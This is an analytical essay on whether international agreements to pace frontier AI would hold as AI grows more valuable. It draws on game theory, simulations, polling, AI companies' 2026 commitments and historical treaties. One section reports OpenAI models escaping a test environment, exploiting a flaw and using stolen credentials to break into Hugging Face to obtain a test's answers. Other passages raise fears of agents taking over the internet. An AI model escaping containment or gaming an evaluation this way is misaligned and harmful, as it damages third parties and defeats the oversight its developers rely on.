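In the two dilemmas, the temptation to defect (T) rises in proportion to what both players gain from cooperating (C). In the Beijing game, cooperation becomes more attractive as the stake grows, and only the loss from misplaced trust gets worse. None of the three games covers the case that threatens an AI agreement, in which T rises while C stays fixed.

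Gradual growth can still help with AI as long as C is larger than T. As T approaches C, a state has to be surer that its rival is holding back. Years of verified compliance could give it that confidence, especially if T rises slowly. Once T exceeds C, a state is tempted to defect even if it trusts its rival, and only the threat of a later response can deter it.

AI may also advance in large steps. If one advance takes the parties from useful software to a possible military victory, their situation will resemble the jump from 2 to 14 more than the gradual path.

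### People in the roles of governments

Experiments in which students play for small sums leave out rival armies and advisers who disagree about the danger. Crisis exercises include some of these features. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 such games over four years. They found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe but hard to achieve. Companies' interests often conflicted with those of states.

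Players in these games used cyber operations widely, mostly to spy on other teams. Spying can make cheating on an agreement less attractive, since a rival that steals a secret model shortens the cheater's lead. It can also expose a violation before any official inspector does. But states that expect spies will hide their laboratories better, and an attack on a laboratory could itself start a crisis.

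In the games, governments and the public were always dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI, unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in anticipating what came next. An agreement that sets its limits by today's systems would fall behind in the same way.

Such games can reveal ways for an agreement to fail that are missing from a model with four payoffs, but they are a poor guide to how often real agreements would fail. The argument depends on how dangerous AI is and what the winner gets, and a game's designers choose both. They can also set the players' attitudes. In one version of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the American government is far more competent and worried about AI than participants expect the real one to be, and it leads an international pause. In another version, China has that role.

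RAND's exercises focus on how a government would make decisions. In its Day After AGI series, participants play senior officials on the committee that advises the American president on national security. They face a sudden crisis that also signals much larger changes to come, discuss options from their staffs, and recommend a response. Everyone plays an American official, so the exercises can show what the United States might propose but not whether China would accept it or keep its word.

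RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants in one scenario split according to what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. They all saw the same scenario, so the difference came from their own judgement of the risks. This fits the models in which the outcome depends on the balance between prize and catastrophe. It also means that the choice of participants can largely determine the result of an exercise. An organiser who invites mostly safety researchers will probably see more deals than one who invites mostly defence officials.

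The longer participants thought the advantage from being first would last, the more seriously they took options that might help the United States but destabilise its relations with China. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last. Officials in a real crisis may therefore not know how large T is. They might break an agreement for an advantage that turns out to be temporary, or keep one because they underestimate what they could gain.

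In the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants needed international cooperation to manage models and risks that crossed borders, but negotiations begun during the crisis were too slow to help. The governments also relied on the developer's own account of its model, so they could not judge the danger with confidence. Both findings favour settling terms and inspections well in advance, because a six-month response window is of little use if the parties to an agreement spend most of it arguing about what happened.

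Researchers have begun to run similar simulations with AI models as the players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totalling more than 300 turns. The scenarios varied the source of pressure, such as fear of a first strike or competition for resources with a deadline. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a negotiation between two defence ministers over limits on autonomous weapons, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma written into the story.

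Simulations like these are easy to repeat, so researchers could raise T in small steps and hold everything else constant, which is hardly possible with officials. But they would learn only how the models respond. A model has no country to lose, and when its instructions already rank the outcomes, as in the story of the two ministers, it does not have to judge how bad each outcome would be, the question that divided RAND's participants.

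### What the public wants

Governments also answer to the public. In a US poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of adults thought AI in the country was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly (summarised in Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too quickly. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel from 24 to 28 September 2026, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

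People who think AI is developing too fast may still be unwilling to give up the benefits of faster development. Respondents to the poll were also asked what the government should prioritise. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Most gave the same rating to growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

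If 80 percent rate human control as highly important and 45 percent rate competition with China the same way, at least 25 percent must hold both views. They could give both answers because they rated each aim separately. An agreement that China also keeps would let them have both. If China refused to join or cheated, they would have to choose, and the ratings do not show which aim they would give up. The ratings also do not show how much economic growth people would trade for a slower pace.

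The answers suggest that competition with China matters less to the public than to the government. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, while fewer than half of adults consider that competition highly important. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI. But voters may not press for a treaty, since 39 percent trusted neither party to deal with AI well.

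Public opinion could help hold an agreement together, as Dickens expects, but a single poll cannot show whether public support for restraint is growing as fast as the value of AI. Voters who want a slower pace can punish a president for openly leaving an agreement, but not for running a military programme they don't know about. If a pause began to reduce employment or growth, some of the same voters might want to end it, since most of them also consider the economy highly important.

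## What AI companies did as the stakes rose

No company or government has yet signed an agreement that limits AI capability, so the closest evidence on whether one would last comes from AI companies' voluntary commitments. The companies revised these commitments several times between 2023 and December 2026, while the value of their products multiplied.

### Promises to stop alone

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training all systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. No leading company paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment (how well their behaviour matched what people intended) to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models,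 in his view, can teach researchers far more. Amodei heads a company that did not pause, so he has an interest in this argument, but if he is right, the benefit of a pause has grown along with its cost.

The companies wrote safety frameworks instead of pausing. These frameworks base the safeguards a model needs on what it can do. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Under its Preparedness Framework, published that December, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. No model was close to these limits, so the companies gave up almost nothing by making these promises.

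Both companies later made allowances for competition. Anthropic stated in October 2024 that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer.

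In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had turned towards growth and competitiveness, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. If careful developers paused alone, it argued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic kept a narrower promise. When it has a significant lead, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until the lead is gone.

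These revisions all concern S, the payoff from holding back alone. They don't show how a company would treat a rival that was also holding back, so they are weak evidence about the temptation T − C. A company could have made them in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### Offers to slow down together

Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It said it would slow down if others verifiably did the same.

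On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* how two of the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

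A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. A company gives up no revenue when its employees sign such a statement, and it would benefit from better tools for checking rivals whatever it intended to do with its own models.

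OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

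OpenAI made these pauses without waiting for its rivals to join, which counts in its favour. But it was repairing its own failures, and it resumed work within about two weeks each time. A company that cared only about its own security and reputation might have done the same.

### The September essay

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement (using AI to build the next generation of AI). The other was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet.

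He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

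Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development. Amodei hoped that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Everyone would keep their relative position and give up only speed, which makes the proposal attractive to a company near the front.

Rivals agreed within hours. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Altman's reply, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and takes its title from the reply of Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts endorsements from the four biggest laboratories in nine hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of them, called the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one. By 16 September, ABC News was reporting disagreement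 over a coordinated slowdown (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

Shares in AI suppliers fell on Monday 14 September. Nvidia lost 3.4 percent, or $176.6 billion of market value, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, lost 7.3 percent, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 percent in Tokyo. But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, attributes the split to the fact that chipmakers need their customers to keep building data centres, while the customers might profit from building fewer. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of the proposal, had no listed shares and so no market price.

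The broader market reacted mildly. The S&P 500 fell by 0.5 percent, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) mentions other causes, including rising oil prices and an expected increase in interest rates. Nvidia had also lost about 5 percent over the four previous trading days. It had gained $441.5 billion in market value on 27 August, after an optimistic sales forecast, which was two and a half times what it lost on 14 September. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so prices should have fallen much further if investors had believed that companies would hold AI back for years. Investors seem to have expected little or no slowdown.

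### A faster company and a public listing

Anthropic had meanwhile opened its internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported METR's findings for the Associated Press on 5 November in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that it had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and thought much of the acceleration came from AI helping with research. It warned that the result might not hold for messier tasks and that earlier progress might have been greater than the records showed.

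This finding is compatible with Amodei's call to slow down, although the headline contrasted the two. METR compared one year with the year before, and most of the later year came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate cannot show whether Anthropic sped up or slowed down afterwards. It does indicate how large a slowdown would have to be, since Anthropic could halve its pace and still advance as fast as it did in autumn 2025.

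Outside access worked up to a point. METR could publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits verification as well as restraint, because as research secrets become more valuable, a company has more reason to hide the evidence that would reassure its rivals.

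Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each and raised $81 billion, more than any company before it. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The following week the share price fell below $83.

### What the second essay committed to

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, which contained Anthropic's most specific restraint so far. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company had taken or was taking these steps:

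- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment.
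- It is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier.

Amodei proposed that legislation require a longer wait for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than their predecessors. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter of that initial period. The gap roughly shows how much restraint the company will practise alone and how much more it says it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

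Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that it made an accident or harsh regulation less likely. They may also have reacted to something else, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions weekend rumours that the company had used AI to defeat encryption. One day's price is not enough to determine which explanation is right, but the rise is hard to reconcile with investors expecting a large loss from the delay.

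### How much the restraint cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which models the course of AI development, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. By his estimates, the calendar length of a delay can matter very little.

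| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
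| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because staff can keep improving training methods and existing models, and the postponed model benefits from what they learn. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. His figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain, and he assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Even so, the figures suggest that Anthropic would give up about 3 percent of a three-month lead.

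If new models brought in all of Anthropic's $5.4 billion revenue growth in the third quarter, and a delay pushes later growth back by the same length of time, a full six-week setback would cost about $2.5 billion a quarter, or 15 percent of third-quarter revenue. A setback of two or three days would cost about $150 million, or less than 1 percent. These figures are probably too high, because customers are still finding new uses for the models they have. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that everything Anthropic currently sells stays available.

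Another possibility is that the delay was mostly due to scheduling. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose the company if it were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. A third said that transferring researchers was a real sacrifice. That seems right, because researchers who are securing a model are not improving the next one, and Anthropic has assigned the first group of researchers to this work indefinitely.

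The costliest restraint of 2026 was probably involuntary. Over the summer, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures interrupted sales of finished products on a larger scale than any company's voluntary pause has.

### Should a company stop alone?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly small. If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and all progress stops during each wait, the policy delays that AI by 84 days. He had earlier compared AI companies to drivers in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks a company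 that may be about to destroy the world has to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

The usual reply is that if a careful company stops, careless ones will build the technology instead. One of StanislavKrym's commenters illustrates this with numbers. If a company sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 percent if someone else does, then stopping alone makes everyone less safe. But stopping could also persuade others to stop. If a joint halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, the company should stop alone when it sees more than a 57 percent chance that the others will follow. If the company trusts itself no more than its rivals, so that its own figure is also 60 percent, any chance of persuading them is enough. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much safer the company is than its competitors, which its own leaders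 are poor judges of.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough to justify its strategy. Amodei's theory is that a leading company with good safety practices leads others to improve theirs, partly through recruitment. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that a company which leads in order to set an example also pushes its rivals to race faster. The AI Futures Project instead wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the Project thinks the companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing.

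The commenter's calculation does not include money. Even a company that cared only about safety could refuse to be the only one to stop, so Anthropic's decision in February does not by itself show that growing profits had tempted it. Anthropic might have reasoned the same way if the potential profits had not changed and it had become less confident in its competitors.

### What moved the companies

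The companies' unilateral promises weakened as revenue grew. But they offered more often to hold back together in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the steepest growth on record, and the two companies with the most revenue then delayed some of their own work. Rising value is therefore unlikely to explain most of the companies' behaviour, because it should have made their restraint decline steadily.

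Commercial pressure best explains why AI companies did not do more. Anthropic's wait is a fraction of the one it recommends, and the company kept the evidence most useful to rivals out of METR's report. But commercial pressure sometimes favoured restraint. Restraint can help with recruitment, and a newly listed company has reason to fear an accident. A profitable company also keeps its competitive position if everyone slows down together.

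Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses. Amodei names the Hugging Face breach as one of his reasons for writing the first essay, but he denies that any incident prompted the pretraining delay. Public alarm had grown too. In the week before the first essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. 凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) describes an uproar on social media that pushed the industry's leaders to respond.

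Anthropic cited Washington's preference for growth when it dropped its pledge in February. By November, political incentives had shifted toward restraint. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expected the balance of power in Washington to change soon and noted growing calls for restrictions on AI. A company that expects regulation can gain from proposing the rules and showing that it already follows a mild version of them. Amodei's proposals are stricter than one would expect from that motive alone, since he would let the government block training runs and let states pass tougher laws.

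Incidents and alarm are the main evidence against premise 3, the claim that the forces behind restraint grow more slowly than the value at stake. More capable agents are more valuable, but they can also do more damage when they escape, which makes their failures more frightening. In 2026, incidents and alarm led to a response within days or weeks. But the response was small compared with the value at stake, and OpenAI resumed training once it had tightened its controls.

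The offers of joint restraint also don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a chief executive could sincerely make such an offer in either. Only a working agreement could distinguish the two, because a company would then have to pass up a gain while its rivals were holding back.

Anthropic will face a harder decision in January, though still a unilateral one. If its safeguards are not ready and a competitor has released a clearly better model, delaying further would lose it customers as well as time.

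## Agreements outside AI whose subject gained or lost value

Governments have agreed to leave other valuable things alone, and a few of those things later rose or fell sharply in value. The cases below include treaties between rival states, for which AI companies' pledges are not a substitute.

### Minerals on the deep seabed

Nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, many of them outside any country's waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed outside national waters the common heritage of mankind. Under the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, no state may claim any of it, and nobody can gain a recognised right to its minerals outside the convention's rules. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining and must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard to developing countries.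 The convention allows mining, but countries have to wait for common rules and give up part of the proceeds.

The original, stricter terms required mining companies to transfer technology to developing countries and to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, and limited production. President Reagan refused to sign because of these terms. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) dropped the compulsory transfers, the production limits and the members' duty to pay for a mine for the Enterprise. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the world's largest economy, the United States. Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, judged that these changes removed the obstacle to the main industrial powers joining. Most of them then joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention.

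Developing countries gave up little of immediate value in 1994, because nobody was close to mining. The duty to share benefits survived but has not yet led to any payments. The International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future* describes work since 2018 on three formulas for dividing royalties and on a fund for ocean research and training. In July 2023 the Authority's members asked for further work on both.

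Meanwhile the minerals became more important to governments, since China refines much of the world's cobalt and nickel. The evidence on their market value is more mixed. In Ocean News' *Offshore Industry Welcomes Executive Order on Critical Seabed Minerals*, the head of an industry association says demand for the two metals is "accelerating at an unprecedented pace", but the association's members would profit from mining. Cobalt's price fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024 and nickel's by about a third, partly because many carmakers switched to batteries that contain neither.

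President Trump gave national security as a main reason for *Executive Order 14285* (April 2025). He told officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under American law, without the International Seabed Authority's approval. He also asked them whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible.

Companies have requested or received areas under US law in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, these areas equal about half of what the International Seabed Authority has designated for mining. Most of the applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some of the areas overlap with seabed that the Authority reserves to benefit developing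 countries.

One applicant, The Metals Company, also has two subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, that explore the seabed under contracts with the Authority. Its American subsidiary is seeking permission from the United States to mine. The Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and the two sponsored subsidiaries sued. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that the court's interim orders of 18 July leave the main dispute open. That month, the council again delayed its mining rules and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

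By December 2026 nobody had begun commercial deep-sea mining. Mathlouthi (2026) writes in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States has begun to license commercial recovery in international waters, but officials were still reviewing permit applications in November. They had certified The Metals Company's application to explore, a step that conservation groups are challenging in court (for one plaintiff's account, see the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company's shares rose 13 percent on 9 November, when it said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

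Investors still seem unsure what the minerals are worth. The first sale of deep-sea mining leases in American waters, on 19 November, drew only one bidder, which bought two 20-year leases covering millions of acres for the minimum price of $3 million each (Wieffering, 2026, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*). Three lawsuits against the sale may have kept other companies away.

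The United States never joined the convention, so it is not breaking a promise, but the case shows that the convention has few defences against a powerful outsider. Members can refuse to recognise an American company's right to the minerals, which would hurt a company that needed foreign customers. But Trump's order also asks officials to look into storing seabed metals in the national defence stockpile and signing contracts to buy them. If the government buys the metals itself, foreign recognition matters much less.

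Members have reacted differently. Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) counts more than 40 governments that support a moratorium in international waters. Japan, a member, has signed a non-binding agreement on seabed mining with the United States. *Deep Sea Mining and the Logic of Contracting Around the Commons* (Evans and Brett, 2026) treats that agreement as a sign of the Authority's weakness. In the terms used for AI, T rose as the minerals became more important, while C stayed near zero because miners who complied with the convention could not profit until the Authority had rules under which they could start mining.

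### Paying Ecuador to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground in the ITT oil fields, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon, if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half the revenue Ecuador would give up. By August 2013, when Correa abandoned the plan, the fund set up for these payments had received about $13 million. The state oil company began production there in 2016.

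The price of oil rose from about $70 a barrel to about $100 between Ecuador's offer to leave the oil in the ground and the offer's withdrawal, so restraint did become more expensive. But this explains little of the failure, since donors had paid less than half a percent of the original request. The request wasn't obviously too high, either. Ecuador estimated that leaving the oil alone would avoid about 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so it was asking for $9 a tonne, less than European companies were paying for emission permits when the fund opened in 2010. The true climate benefit would have been smaller, though, because other producers would have pumped more oil to replace some of Ecuador's.

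Donors also had reasons to distrust Ecuador. It had defaulted on some of its foreign debt in 2008, and Correa kept open the option of drilling. Donors would have received certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador drilled, but they would have had to rely on the same government to pay it. Spreading the payments over 13 years limited this risk, since donors could have stopped paying when drilling started.

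Free-riding probably mattered more. Every country would have shared the climate benefit whether or not it paid, and no rule set how much each should give. In 2010 Germany, an early supporter, decided against paying into the fund, partly because its development minister did not want to set a precedent of paying countries for not doing something. Other oil producers could have made the same offer. It is unclear from the record how much each motive mattered, but even a donor who fully trusted Ecuador had good reason to let someone else pay.

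Even without the money, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose in an August 2023 referendum to stop drilling in the area, which by then produced more than 50,000 barrels a day. The government had a year to comply. It closed the first well in August 2024 and said that closing the rest would take until 2029. In 2007, there would have been no wells to close, and no workers or budgets depended on the oil.

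### How substitutes made ozone protection cheap

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals that industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original agreement required rich countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. The cost of restraint then fell because substitutes arrived faster than most people expected, and some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. In 1992 governments brought the full phase-out in rich countries forward to 1996.

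The agreement helped produce the substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. A replacement that cost more than CFCs had no market until governments restricted CFCs.

The United States had little temptation to keep using CFCs, because cutting its use was in its interest whatever other countries did. A government analysis from the late 1980s estimated that halving American CFC use would cost about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted.

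China and India expected to build many millions of refrigerators, and CFCs were the cheapest way to cool them. Poorer countries like these got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund paid their additional cost of switching. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. Rich countries paid according to the UN's scale of contributions, which left less room for free-riding than Ecuador's appeal for donations did.

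Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the protocol, and restricted imports of some products that contained them. As more countries joined, outsiders had a smaller market. The fund raised the payoff from complying, while the trade measures lowered the payoff from staying out. The Seabed Authority has had neither a working payment system nor a trade penalty. But the protocol's success is little evidence of how either tool would work when the restricted activity is becoming more valuable, because the fund had to cover only a modest, shrinking cost.

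Some companies cheated anyway. World production of CFCs was due to end in 2010, yet emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The scientists published the discovery in 2018, and emissions had dropped again by 2019. The five-year delay did limited harm to the ozone layer, but it would be far too long for an AI agreement with a response window of a few months.

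### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

Giving a country technology in return for restraint can bring it closer to a nuclear weapon. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller disputed the wider link in 2017, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely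 to acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more costly. Fuhrmann's finding about threats is more relevant here because it suggests that the same help becomes riskier as a weapon becomes more valuable to the recipient.

North Korea is the clearest failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, when it could still count on Soviet support, which it lost as the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, as an American invasion of Iraq approached, and tested a bomb in 2006. A weapon had become more valuable to its leaders, but they had also received less than they expected for restraint,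 and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

Nuclear weapons became less valuable to South Africa as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola. The government dismantled its six weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It was also trying to end its isolation, and may not have wanted to leave the weapons to the majority government that would follow.

Ukraine is the hardest case for the rising-cost argument to explain. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Few countries have seen the value of a nuclear deterrent rise so much, yet Ukraine did not respond by building one. Russia could have attacked the project before it produced a bomb, and Ukraine risked losing the Western support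 its defence depended on. The invasion made Ukraine more dependent on that support, so the penalty for defecting rose along with the temptation, contrary to premise 3.

### Why cartels end

Cartels are the closest thing to a large sample of agreements whose members are tempted to cheat. In a 2006 literature review, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year or two and others survive for more than a decade. Cheating destroys some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that new competitors and changing economic conditions cause more trouble.

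*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) examined 81 international cartels. Competition authorities ended most of them before the temptation to cheat alone had broken them up. Cartels were less likely to collapse on their own if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to if they had punished members for suspected cheating. A cartel that has to punish its members is probably already in trouble, so this does not show that punishment is harmful.

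These results give some support to adjustable terms, but the sample is seriously biased. Researchers mostly know about cartels that the authorities caught, so the quietest and most stable ones may never appear in the data. Cartel members also had to hide their agreements from the law, while governments could monitor an AI treaty openly and enforce it in their own courts.

### What carries over to AI

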